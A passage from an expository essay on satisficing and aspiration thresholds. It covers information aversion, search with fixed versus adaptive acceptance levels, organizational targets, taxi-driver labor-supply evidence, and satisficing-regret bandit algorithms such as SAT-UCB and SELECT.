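Diecidue and van de Ven's softer model also distinguishes between all three outcomes. With the bonus and penalty of 25 used before, the cutoffs of two thirds and one third both lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agents frozen at 40 and 80 would both act on the signal and average 70. They would still ignore a weaker signal, such as one showing whether the gamble's chance is 0.6 or 0.4. The agent frozen at 40 would keep the sure 50 either way, and the agent frozen at 80 would gamble either way. Each would average 50, while an agent that maximized its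 average payoff would get 55.

### Paying to avoid free news

Good's theorem may not hold for an agent whose threshold moves, though some movements don't affect its choices. Bordley and LiCalzi consider an agent whose target always moves part of the way from its original value towards the outcome being judged. Suppose the original target is 80 and it moves halfway. An outcome of 100 raises the target to 90 and still meets it, while an outcome of 50 lowers the target to 65 and still misses it. The agent therefore chooses as if its target had stayed at 80.

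Suppose instead that the agent adapts its threshold to news about the odds, as Simon described. When the signal shows 0.9, its threshold becomes 80 and it takes the gamble. When the signal shows 0.1, its threshold becomes 40 and it keeps the sure 50. It averages 70, the same as the agent that maximizes its average payoff.

But suppose the agent foresees all this and judges it by its current threshold. If that threshold is 40, the agent is certain to reach it by taking the sure 50 without looking. If it looks, it will take the gamble half the time, and the gamble will fail one time in ten. Its chance of reaching 40 falls to 0.95, so it would rather not look. An agent whose current threshold is 80 worries instead that a bad signal will make it settle for 50.

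| Threshold now | Chance of reaching it without the signal | Chance of reaching it with the signal | Most it would pay to avoid the signal | Average payoff if it pays that much | Average payoff if it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

Each agent would pay to avoid free information that would raise its average payoff. Each expects to make a choice after the signal that is a mistake by its present threshold, which violates the same assumption that Skyrms's compulsive loser violates. If the present threshold is what matters, as it does for the traveller with a train to catch, the agent is right to pay. If the underlying utility is the average payoff, the agent is paying to avoid an improvement. An agent that did not foresee the change in its threshold would have no reason to refuse the signal and would collect the 70.

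### Wakker's result on aversion to information

Agents that don't maximize expected utility can also turn down free information when their tastes stay the same. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved a converse of Good's theorem that concerns independence, a basic requirement of expected utility theory. Under independence, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery.

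Suppose a woman prefers a sure 30 to an 80% chance of 40, but prefers a 20% chance of 40 to a 25% chance of 30. The second pair is the first preceded by a draw that she has a one in four chance of surviving and that otherwise leaves her with nothing. Her preference reverses, so she violates independence. Before she chooses from the second pair, someone offers to tell her for free whether she has survived the draw. She knows that if she hears she has, she will take the sure 30. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing the 25% chance of 30, which she likes less than the 20% chance of 40, so she declines. Wakker showed that any violation of independence leads to some situation like this one.

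An agent with a frozen threshold never makes this pair of choices. If its threshold is 35, it chooses the 40 both times, and if its threshold is 20, it chooses the 30 both times. A moving threshold can produce the reversal if it is 20 whenever one option is certain and 35 when every option is unlikely to pay out.

Strictly, Wakker's theorem does not cover an agent whose threshold moves with news. He assumed that receiving information leaves the agent's utilities unchanged, and he set aside motives such as fear of bad news or a wish to avoid responsibility, which he thought a model should include explicitly. But this agent refuses information for the same reason as the agents the theorem does cover. It foresees that the information will lead it to a choice it now likes less.

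Schlee narrowed the result in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* by showing that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition, even if it violates independence. The threshold example follows the same pattern, since only a signal that leaves some of the risk unresolved can hurt the agent. If the signal revealed the gamble's actual outcome, an agent with a present threshold of 40 would take the gamble and get 100 when it was going to pay, and take the 50 when it was not. It would reach 40 every time, even if its threshold had risen to 80 on the good news.

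Wakker hoped that his result would count in favour of independence, since he thought a theory of rational choice should never advise refusing free information. He conceded that his argument might look circular, and that it could be read as a proposal about which conditions decision theory should adopt. Etchart-Vincent (2002) argues in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* that the usual case against agents who violate independence depends on assumptions that often go unstated. One is that the agent chooses afresh at each point, considering only what lies ahead. An agent could instead violate independence while carrying out its original plan.

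The woman in the example would accept the information if she could commit herself beforehand to taking the 80% chance of 40. Wakker's argument depends on her being unable to do this. Freezing a threshold is one way to make such a commitment. If the agent with a present threshold of 40 could freeze it there before the signal arrived, it would have no reason to pay 10 to avoid looking. It would also have no use for the signal, and it would average 50. To average 70, it would need a rule that let the signal set the threshold, and a reason to accept that rule while its threshold was still 40.

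## What does a frozen threshold cost when the goal proves easy or impossible?

A threshold that suits one set of options can be badly wrong for another. The size of the mistake is easiest to calculate in a search problem, where an agent pays a fixed cost to see each offer, one at a time, and decides when to stop.

### The best acceptance level

Suppose each offer x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and seeing an offer costs 0.02. The agent can search for as long as it likes and wants the highest average payoff after costs. Let r be its acceptance level, the lowest offer it will take. An agent holding an offer of exactly r should be indifferent between stopping and searching once more. One more search costs c and helps only if the new offer is higher than r, so the best acceptance level satisfies:

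**c = E[max(x − r, 0)]**

The right-hand side is the average improvement from one more search. A new offer exceeds r with probability 1 − r, and by (1 − r)/2 on average when it does, so the average improvement is (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives r = 0.8. The agent accepts one offer in five, so it searches five times on average and pays 0.10. The accepted offer averages 0.90, which leaves 0.80 after search costs.

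The acceptance level equals the net payoff, 0.8, because an agent that rejects an offer is back where it started, as McMillan and Rothschild (1994) explain in *Search*. It should therefore reject any offer worth less than a fresh start and accept any worth more.

The best policy in this problem is a fixed threshold, because the agent is in the same position before every search. Simon's informed seller, by contrast, lowered the acceptance price each day because a last day was approaching. If the agent's position changes, its threshold should change too. McMillan and Rothschild mention job seekers, whose search costs may rise the longer they are out of work. If the cost of an offer rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the best threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and an agent that stays at 0.8 nets 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. The threshold should rise when offers are more spread out. If each offer is either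 0 or 1 with equal chances, the average offer is still one half, but the best threshold at a cost of 0.02 is 0.96.

### The wrong market

Now suppose the agent freezes its level at 0.8 and turns out to be wrong about the range of offers.

| Offers run from 0 to | Best acceptance level, and average net payoff from using it | Average net payoff at a frozen level of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.37 |
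| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.81 | 0.63 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | Falls without limit |

When offers run up to 2, the agent accepts three in every five. The offer it takes averages 1.4, and it pays about 0.03 in search costs. It would have netted 0.35 more by holding out for a better offer. The loss from a goal that proves too easy cannot exceed the difference between a good offer and an acceptable one.

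The loss can be much larger when the goal proves too hard. If offers run up to 0.81, the threshold is still realizable, meaning at least one available option reaches it, but only one offer in 81 is high enough. The agent pays 1.62 on average to find an offer worth about 0.8. It would have done better by taking the first offer.

When offers stop at 0.5, no offer can meet the threshold, so the agent searches and pays forever. After 50 searches it has paid 1.00, as much as the best offer it had hoped for. By then it should be almost certain that something is wrong, because if offers really ran up to 1, the chance of seeing 50 in a row below 0.5 would be less than one in a quadrillion. But knowing this does not help an agent that has nowhere else to search. It needs a rule for giving up, and any sensible rule lets evidence decide when the threshold stops applying.

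### Letting the level follow the offers

Michael Rothschild thought it "absurd" to suppose that shoppers know the distribution of prices they face. In *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (1974), he cites Joseph Gastwirth's earlier finding that the fixed rule can perform badly when the searcher is wrong about the distribution. Rothschild therefore worked out the best rule for a shopper who starts out uncertain. This shopper knows which prices are possible but not how common each one is, pays for each quotation, and cannot return to a store after leaving it. After each quotation, the shopper updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and decides whether to buy.

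Rothschild describes the shopper's policy by an acceptance set, the prices at which the shopper would buy. This set generally grows as the search goes on, because high prices discourage the shopper, who becomes willing to pay more than at the start. Rothschild showed that the search must end within some finite number of visits, because by then the shopper has either bought or become discouraged enough to accept any price.

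The search for high offers works similarly. Suppose the agent knows that offers run either from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 0.5, and considers the two markets equally likely. An offer above 0.5 proves that it is in the richer market, so from then on it uses a level of 0.8. An offer below 0.5 is twice as likely in the poorer market, so each one doubles the odds that the agent is there. If every offer so far has been below 0.5, the best policy is:

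| Offers seen so far | Chance that this is the poorer market | Lowest offer worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Many | Nearly 1 | 0.36 |

This agent nets about 0.55 on average across the two markets. With the best single frozen level, 0.40, it would net about 0.51. If it knew from the start which market it was in, it would average 0.58. Learning from the offers therefore closes more than half of the gap between freezing the level and knowing the market, even though the agent has to pay for everything it learns.

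The agent accepts a first offer of 0.49 but rejects a first offer of 0.7, because it learns from the higher offer that it is in the richer market, where it can expect 0.8 by continuing to search. No single threshold describes this policy. Rothschild noted that acceptance sets can have gaps like this one, but found no gaps when the shopper's initial beliefs belong to a standard family called the Dirichlet distributions. In those cases, a shopper who would buy at one price would also buy at any lower price.

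The learning agent can also seem to contradict itself, for example by refusing 0.47 and then accepting 0.44 from the next buyer. McMillan and Rothschild point out that an agent whose level never changes would gain nothing from being able to return to an earlier offer, since it would reject the offer again. The learning agent might want the 0.47 back, so it would pay a small fee in advance to keep that offer open. This is not a money pump, because the fee buys a real option whose value depends on what the agent learns next.

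Bajoori and Wirtz (2022), in *Delegated search with hidden information and no monetary transfers*, consider a client who sends a procurement team to find the lowest price. If the client knows the distribution of prices, the best instruction is a fixed maximum price. If not, the client can raise the maximum each time the team fails to meet it, as the client would when searching alone. Bajoori and Wirtz suggest that the client may be able to do better if the team knows the distribution.

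Rothschild's shopper needs a full set of initial beliefs about prices. Simon's agent needs less, since it lowers its aspiration when it keeps failing. A learning algorithm can do the same through repeated trials.

### When freezing changes the offers

So far the offers have not depended on the agent's threshold, but they do in an argument by the economist Peter Diamond that McMillan and Rothschild describe. Every store can supply a good for $1, every buyer values it at $2, and each visit to a store costs the buyer a small amount. If the cheapest store charges less than $2, it can raise its price by slightly less than the cost of a visit without losing any customers, because going elsewhere would cost them more than the increase. This holds at every price below $2, so in equilibrium all the stores charge $2, however many there are.

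The buyers do badly here because each one adapts sensibly to the price in front of them. If every buyer could freeze an acceptance price of $1.50, and the stores knew it, no store could sell for more and the price would be $1.50. If only one buyer did this, every store would still charge $2 and that buyer would search forever. The threshold can be met only if enough buyers hold it. It is also hard to hold, because a buyer who found a price of $1.51 would usually do better to pay the extra cent than to visit another store.

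### Gambling for a fixed goal

An agent that cannot search for better offers may be able to gamble instead. Suppose it has 50, its threshold is frozen at 100, and its only way to get more money is an even-money bet that wins 18 times in 38, like a bet on red in American roulette. It keeps betting until it reaches 100 or has nothing left.

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 47% |
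| 25 | 45% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

A single bet of 50 gives the agent the best chance. More generally, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed in 1965 that in an unfavourable game of this kind, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching a fixed goal than bold play, which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. An agent with 60 would stake 40, and if it lost, it would stake its last 20. The house takes a share of every stake on average, so the more the agent bets in total, the more it loses on average.

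An agent that maximized its average payoff would not play, and neither does the agent frozen at 40, which keeps its 50. The agent frozen at 100 gives up an average of 2.6 for a 47% chance of success, which is worthwhile for someone who has no use for less than 100. This average loss grows with the threshold. If the threshold were 1,600, the agent would need to win five bets in a row, so it would succeed about 2.4% of the time and end up with an average of 38.

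The odds matter to this agent because it can pursue its goal in more than one way, like the earlier agent that could choose between a gamble and a coin toss. If it won 20 times in 38, bets of 1 would take it from 50 to 100 about 99.5% of the time, while a single bet of 50 would succeed only 53% of the time. If it thinks the two games are equally likely, any fixed stake gives it a 50% chance of success. If it could find out which game it was playing, it would bet all 50 at once in the bad game and 1 at a time in the good one, raising its chance to 73%.

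People also seem to take more risks when they hold on to a goal that has become harder to reach. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, quoted in Abbas and Matheson's *Utility – Probability Duality*, describes the well-known tendency of people at the races to bet more on long shots as the day goes on. Kahneman and Tversky thought this gave some support to the idea that people who have not adapted to their losses seek risk. A gambler who is down 50 and still thinks in terms of the money he arrived with sees a long shot as his chance to break even, though he would see it as a poor bet if he had accepted the loss.

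### What fixed targets cost an organization

A manager with a fixed target can choose projects that are too risky or too safe. Hupman and Abbas (2014), in *Optimizing Fixed Targets in Organizations Through Simulation*, estimated the resulting loss. In their model, an organization sets a target before it knows which projects will be available, and a manager then picks the project most likely to exceed it. Project outcomes are normally distributed.

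Consider three projects. The first is safe, with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04. The other two are risky, each with a variance of 1, but one has a mean of 0.8 and the other a mean of 0.5. The chance that each will exceed a target is:

| Target | Safe, mean 0.6 | Risky, mean 0.8 | Risky, mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 73% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 58% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 50% | 38% |

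Suppose the organization cares only about the average outcome. If the manager chooses between the safe project and the better risky one, a target of 0.2 leads to the safe one, which is worth 0.2 less. If the choice is between the safe project and the worse risky one, a target of 0.8 leads to the risky one, which is worth 0.1 less. A target of 0.6 gives the right choice in both cases. Hupman and Abbas show that, in general, the higher the target, the less extra return a manager needs before accepting extra risk. Once the target is above a project's mean, the manager will even give up some return to get more risk.

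In their simulation, Hupman and Abbas drew the projects' means and variances at random between 0 and 1. For each set of projects, they calculated the "value gap", the difference in value to the organization between the project it would prefer and the one the manager would choose. They averaged this gap over 10,000 repetitions for each target. In the simplest case, the organization is risk-neutral and the manager chooses between two projects. The best target is then 0.5, the midpoint of the range of means, and a target of 0 gives an average value gap of about 0.05. If project values ranged from $0 to $50 million, that gap would be about $2.5 million per decision.

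When the manager has more projects to choose from, the best target rises and a low target causes a much larger loss. With 20 projects, the loss from a target of 0 is over 0.25, about five times the loss with two. A larger set of projects is more likely to include one with a high mean and a low variance, and a manager with a high target is more likely to pick it. The best target falls as the organization becomes more averse to risk, and reaches zero if the aversion is strong enough. It also falls when projects with higher means have higher variances, as investments often do. In that case, any target above a certain level causes almost no loss.

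The best target depends on the range of options. If an organization sets the best target for a manager choosing between two projects and then freezes it, the target will be too low once the manager has 20 to choose from, even if the projects are no better on average.

These figures come from Hupman and Abbas's model, not from measured losses in real firms. The model assumes that outcomes are normally distributed and that the organization knows the number of projects and the distribution of their means and variances. It also leaves out the effect of targets on motivation. Hupman and Abbas cite Locke and Latham's research on goals and persistence, and a target that loses 0.05 through bad choices might be worth having if it made people work harder.

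### The aspiration equivalent

An organization that knows its own utility function can do better than picking one number in advance. Abbas and Matheson's aspiration equivalent gives a target for each option. First, scale the utility function so that the worst possible outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The aspiration equivalent of an uncertain option X is then the amount t for which:

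**P(X > t) = expected utility of X**

The agent works out each option's aspiration equivalent and picks the option most likely to exceed its own. Since that probability equals the option's expected utility, the agent makes the same choice as an expected-utility maximizer.

Suppose an executive cares only about the average payoff. Payoffs run from 0 to 100, and each project's payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere in that project's range.

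| Project | Range of payoffs | Average payoff | Aspiration equivalent | Chance of exceeding it | Chance of exceeding 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 40 to 100 | 70 | 58 | 70% | 83% |
| C | 51 to 59 | 55 | 54.6 | 55% | 100% |

If A is the only project, the right target is 50. When B and C become available, a manager whose target is frozen at 50 picks C, which is certain to exceed it, and the executive gets an average of 55 instead of 70. A manager who compares each project with its own aspiration equivalent picks B.

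Raising the target to 58, the aspiration equivalent of B, solves the problem for the current projects but may not work for new ones. A project that always pays between 59 and 61 would always exceed 58, so a manager with that target would choose it over B and earn 10 less on average. The target must be recalculated for each option because it depends on the option's distribution as well as the executive's preferences.

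In an example from Abbas and Matheson, a project manager has a revenue target of $3 million and an 85% chance of reaching it, then finds a better plan that makes reaching it almost certain. Abbas and Matheson consider it unreasonable to keep the old target, partly because managers might then have little reason to aim for the higher revenues that the new forecast allows. To update the target, they first calculate the risk tolerance that would make $3 million the right target under the original forecast. This is $2.3 million, where a larger figure means more willingness to gamble. They then use the same risk tolerance with the new forecast and get a target of $4.1 million, which the manager has a 95% chance of reaching.

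If the company had kept the target at $3 million, it would have been acting as if its risk tolerance had dropped to roughly $1.3 million. To keep its preferences the same, it has to change the target. Doing so doesn't expose it to a money pump, because every choice still maximizes the expected value of the same utility function.

Using the aspiration equivalent as the threshold avoids the losses from freezing but gives up much of the convenience. To calculate it, an agent needs all the values and probabilities that Simon's agent does without, and with those it could maximize expected utility directly. Abbas and Matheson therefore present it mainly as a way for organizations that already manage by targets to choose better ones.

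### Taxi drivers and the day's target

Economists can test whether people stick to fixed targets by studying taxi drivers who choose their own hours. Suppose a driver earns $30 an hour on a busy day and $15 an hour on a quiet one, and goes home each day after making $180. Because of the target, the driver works 6 hours on the busy day and 12 on the quiet one, working longer when the pay is lower, and earns $360 in 18 hours. The same 18 hours would bring in $405 if split evenly between the two days, and $450 if the driver worked 12 hours on the busy day and 6 on the quiet one.

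Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found signs of this behaviour in three samples of drivers. The drivers' hourly earnings varied from day to day, with no connection between one day's earnings and the next. In two of the samples, drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. For inexperienced drivers, the wage elasticity averaged about −1, so a 1% increase in hourly earnings went with about a 1% cut in hours, as a fixed daily income target would produce. Experienced drivers responded less negatively in two of the three samples, so they may have learned to avoid the mistake. Camerer and colleagues concluded that drivers, or at least inexperienced ones, decide how much to work "one day at a time".

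Henry Farber disputed this finding in a series of papers. In *Is tomorrow another day?*, he found that the time New York drivers ended their shifts depended mainly on how many hours they had worked and only slightly on how much they had earned. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he estimated a model that allowed each driver to have a reference level of income. He found that drivers might have such a level, but it varied a great deal from day to day for the same driver, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it, so it was not a frozen threshold.

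Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, showed that the two sets of results could be compatible. In their model, drivers' expectations set targets for both hours and income. Using Farber's data, Crawford and Meng could account for both his finding that drivers stop according to their hours and the negative elasticities that Camerer and colleagues found.

Farber later obtained much better data, covering every trip in every New York taxi from 2009 to 2013. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) reports that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have anticipated the increase. Farber also estimated that drivers could have anticipated about seven eighths of the variation in earnings. Since their expectations would already reflect that part, an expectations-based target could affect only a small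 part of what drivers do. The size of the data set makes this the strongest evidence against the idea that New York drivers generally work to a fixed daily income.

Whether drivers work toward an income target is not settled for drivers everywhere. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* uses a different source of variation, the cancelled bookings and missing passengers that drivers in Singapore repeatedly deal with. These are closer to pure bad luck than a slow day is, because a driver may also learn something from a slow day about the hours ahead. The drivers' responses fit income targeting, both in whether they kept working and in how hard they worked.

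Thakral and Tô's *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021) could reconcile these findings. It found that drivers worked less after earning more, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than earnings from earlier in the day. Thakral and Tô estimated a model in which drivers work towards a reference point that adjusts, with a delay, when earnings differ from what the driver expected. A driver who has an unusually good morning has mostly adjusted to it by the evening and works a normal shift. A driver who gets the same windfall late in the day is ahead of the reference point and goes home early. On this account, drivers do have targets but adjust them slowly, and they lose money mainly during the delay.

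Some workers may have good reasons to keep a rigid target. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle taxi drivers in western Kenya, who reported how much cash they needed each day. Many seemed to treat that day's need as their target. Dupas and Robinson conjecture that the target is a commitment device. The work is physically demanding, so a driver is always tempted to stop early, and a personal rule of earning enough for the day's needs keeps him going. If they are right, a driver who lowered his target whenever business was slow would lose his protection against quitting early when he needed it most, though one drawback of keeping the target fixed is that he goes home early on good days.

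## Can a learning algorithm with a fixed threshold cope when the threshold is out of reach?

The searcher with a threshold frozen at 0.8 paid to search forever in a market where no offer exceeded 0.5, because it had no rule for giving up. Machine learning researchers have worked out such rules for a related problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns about each one only by trying it. Their algorithms keep the threshold fixed but specify in advance what the agent does if nothing meets it.

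### Two kinds of regret

In this problem, called the multi-armed bandit after the slot machine, the agent faces several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Each round it picks one and receives a reward that varies randomly around that option's average. It has to try options to learn about them, but each round spent on a poor option could have gone to a good one.

The usual measure of this cost is standard regret. Write r\* for the average reward of the best option and r(aₜ) for the average reward of the option chosen in round t. Then:

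**Standard regret = Σₜ (r\* − r(aₜ))**

Satisficing regret instead measures the shortfall from a threshold, S:

**Satisficing regret = Σₜ max(S − r(aₜ), 0)**

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, explain that this definition gives the agent no credit for exceeding the threshold, so a very good round cannot make up for a bad one. With four options, the two kinds of regret per round are:

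| Option's average reward | Standard regret | Satisficing regret, threshold 0.5 | Satisficing regret, threshold 0.7 | Satisficing regret, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Here an option meets the threshold if its average reward does. The agent in the earlier examples looked at the chance that a single outcome would reach the threshold and treated all failures alike. Under satisficing regret, an average reward of 0.6 is a smaller failure than one of 0.2.

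This difference matters when the threshold is out of reach. At a threshold of 1.5, the agent loses at least 0.7 in every round, so its satisficing regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Its losses beyond 0.7 per round add up to its standard regret, so it does best by looking for the best option, as an agent without a threshold would. An agent that only counted how often it chose an acceptable option would have no reason to prefer an option worth 0.8 to one worth 0.2.

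### Fixed thresholds without a fallback

When the threshold is realizable, the agent can stop exploring once it has found an acceptable option. Ordinary bandit algorithms keep exploring, because another option might still be slightly better than the current favourite. They try each inferior option a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so their satisficing regret also grows if any of those options is below the threshold.

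Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard showed in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) that regret can stay bounded if the agent only needs to be fairly confident, rather than certain, that its option meets the threshold. A later version of their work claimed that regret must otherwise grow logarithmically. Michel and colleagues found that this claim was mistaken because its proof required the agent to find every acceptable option, when one is enough.

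Michel and colleagues' simplest algorithm, Simple-Sat, tries each option once. It then plays the option with the highest observed average if that average meets the threshold, and otherwise picks an option at random. When the threshold is realizable, the expected satisficing regret never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the agent plays. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 1.5, no observed average can reach it, so the agent picks at random forever. With the four options in the table, it earns on average 0.3 less per round than the best option would, or 2,100 less over 7,000 rounds.

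A more refined rule can fail in the same way. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule that multiplies each option's surplus or shortfall relative to the threshold by its share of past trials. The agent always picks the option with the highest score. If some option exceeds the threshold, the rule favours options the agent has tried often. If none does, a small share of trials shrinks the weighted shortfall, so the agent turns to options it has neglected.

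When the threshold lies between the averages of the best and second-best options, this rule's standard regret is finite. When no option can reach the threshold, each trial tends to lower the score of the option tried, so the agent keeps switching. In the long run, it tries each option at a rate inversely proportional to how far that option's average falls below the threshold. With the same four options and a threshold of 1.0, it would pick the best one 48% of the time and the worst 12%. With a threshold of 1.5, it would pick the best one only 34% of the time.

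Shinriki and colleagues simulated the rule with eight options and a threshold of 1.0, and its standard regret grew linearly. Lowering the threshold in response to the observed rewards reduced the regret. But their argument for finite regret assumes a fixed threshold, so it does not cover the version that lowers it.

### SAT-UCB

Michel and colleagues' main algorithm, SAT-UCB, keeps the threshold where it is and adds a fallback. For each option it calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the observed average plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. In each round the agent follows the first of these rules that applies:

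1. If any option's observed average meets the threshold, pick one of those options.
2. If any option's upper confidence bound meets the threshold, pick one of those options at random.
3. Otherwise, pick the option with the highest upper confidence bound.

The third rule is an ordinary bandit algorithm called UCB1. The agent uses it only when the evidence suggests that every option is below the threshold.

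If an option's average exceeds the threshold, SAT-UCB's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant. If none does, its standard regret grows logarithmically, as UCB1's does. Michel and colleagues tested SAT-UCB on 20 options with averages from 0 to 0.95 and an unreachable threshold of 1. It did slightly worse than UCB1 at first, because its second rule makes it explore at random, but caught up over longer runs.

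The constant depends partly on how close the unacceptable options come to the threshold. An option just below it can look acceptable until the agent has tried it many times. This is a serious problem when there are infinitely many options, such as all the prices a shop could charge, because some will be as close to the threshold as you like.

### How SELECT works

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, designed an algorithm called SELECT to avoid this problem. It uses an existing bandit algorithm, which they call a learning oracle, to search for good options. The oracle needs only to have standard regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. SELECT works in cycles of three steps:

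1. Run the oracle for a while, then draw one of the choices it made at random. The option chosen is the candidate.
2. Try the candidate a set number of times.
3. Keep choosing the candidate as long as its lower confidence bound, the observed average minus a margin for uncertainty, is at or above the threshold. When the bound falls below the threshold, start a new cycle with a longer run of the oracle.

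With a common choice of oracle and a limited number of options, the first and second steps each last 4 rounds in the first cycle, 16 in the second, 64 in the third and so on. After n trials the margin is √(4 ln n / n). Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the candidate is the best option, which averages 0.8. In the fifth cycle, after 1,024 trials, the margin is about 0.16 and the lower bound is about 0.64, so SELECT discards it. In the sixth cycle, after 4,096 trials, the margin is about 0.09 and the lower bound is about 0.71, so SELECT keeps it.

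Discarding a good candidate does little harm, because the oracle will probably find it again. Keeping a bad one would do a lot of harm, but a candidate whose average is below the threshold lasts only about one more round in the third step on average.

Feng and colleagues prove that SELECT's expected satisficing regret is constant when the best option exceeds the threshold. Each cycle can add about twice as much regret as the one before, but once the cycles are long enough, the chance that another follows is at most a quarter. The expected regret from each further cycle is therefore at most about half that from the last, so the total is finite.

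The constant can still be large. It depends on how far the best option exceeds the threshold. With a fixed number of options, the constant roughly doubles when that distance halves. Feng and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better than this in the worst case. The constant is an average over many runs, and individual runs can be much worse. A second version, SELECT-LITE, makes very bad runs less likely, but its guaranteed limit on the average is higher.

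When the threshold is out of reach, no candidate's lower bound can stay above the threshold for long, so SELECT keeps returning to the oracle for increasingly long runs. The candidate in the second step is a random draw from the oracle's choices, so its expected shortfall from the best option equals the oracle's average shortfall. Feng and colleagues prove that SELECT's standard regret in this case matches the guarantee for the oracle alone, apart from logarithmic factors. The agent never has to conclude that its threshold is impossible, and it never lowers the threshold.

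The same approach works when resources are limited. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, add a fixed budget, such as a cloud operator's total computing time. Whether a threshold is realizable then depends on the budget too. Suppose one option averages 0.8 and uses a unit of the resource each time, another averages 0.6 and uses none, and the budget allows half a unit per round. The best the agent can do is choose each option half the time and average 0.7, so a threshold of 0.65 is realizable but 0.75 is not. The new algorithm tests a mixture's resource use as well as its reward, and saves part of the budget in case the mixture uses more than expected. It keeps both of SELECT's guarantees in slightly modified form.

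### Thresholds of 0.7 and 1.5

Feng and colleagues tested several algorithms on the four options in the table, in runs of 500 to 7,000 rounds, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. They used a variant of SELECT that drops weak candidates earlier and reuses data from previous cycles. Its oracle was either UCB or Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best.

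| Algorithm | Satisficing regret, threshold 0.7 | Standard regret, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT with Thompson sampling | Levels off by about 2,500 rounds; lowest of all | About the same as Thompson sampling alone |
| SELECT with UCB | Levels off by about 2,500 rounds | Higher than with Thompson sampling, but lower than SAT-UCB |
| SAT-UCB | Levels off by about 2,500 rounds | Higher than either version of SELECT |
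| Thompson sampling alone | Keeps growing | About the same as SELECT with Thompson sampling |
| Phased Exploration | Levels off by about 6,000 rounds; highest of all | Grows linearly |

Aurélien Garivier and colleagues designed Phased Exploration in a 2019 paper for an agent that already knows the best option's average. Feng and colleagues replaced that average with the threshold. The method tries all the options equally whenever none seems able to reach the threshold, so with a threshold of 1.5 it keeps trying options it has already found to be poor. It still achieves constant regret when the threshold is realizable, so good performance in that case doesn't show that an algorithm will cope when the threshold is out of reach.

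Feng and colleagues also ran a test with infinitely many options and a smooth reward curve that peaked at 1. At a threshold of 0.3, SELECT's satisficing regret levelled off after about 500 rounds, while SAT-UCB's kept growing. At a threshold of 1.5, which no option could reach, SELECT had slightly more standard regret than SAT-UCB but less than SELECT's oracle had when run alone.

### Settling for an acceptable option

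With a threshold of 0.5, an agent that settles on the 0.6 option has no further satisficing regret, but its standard regret grows by 0.2 every round and reaches 1,400 after 7,000 rounds. Aiming too low causes a loss in every round here, whereas in the search problem it caused only one.

The experiment with a threshold of 0.7 could not show this loss, because only the best option met the threshold. The loss is possible with Michel and colleagues' 20 options, because four of them meet the realizable threshold of 0.8, with averages of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. An agent that settles on the 0.80 option loses 0.15 per round compared with the best. SELECT is more likely to settle on one of the better options, because its oracle looks for the best one. But a low threshold lets a candidate pass the test before the oracle has learned much.

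The loss matters only if the threshold is a substitute for a fuller utility function. A cloud operator that aims to answer 99% of requests within a time limit, an example from Feng and colleagues, loses nothing by settling if users would not notice a better service. But a shop that uses a sales target because it doesn't know how much it could sell may miss out on many sales.

The fallback does not help the shop, because it works only when the threshold is too high. As long as an option meets the threshold, the agent has no reason to look for a better one, and its satisficing regret is constant because it stops looking. To keep its standard regret low as well, it would have to go on exploring. Michel and colleagues suggest studying thresholds that move towards the best option's average, but note that constant regret would not then be possible in every case.

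### When the options change

SAT-UCB and SELECT both assume that each option's average stays the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, divide a run of T rounds into L segments. The averages can change only between segments, and the agent does not know when. In every segment, at least one option has an average above the threshold.

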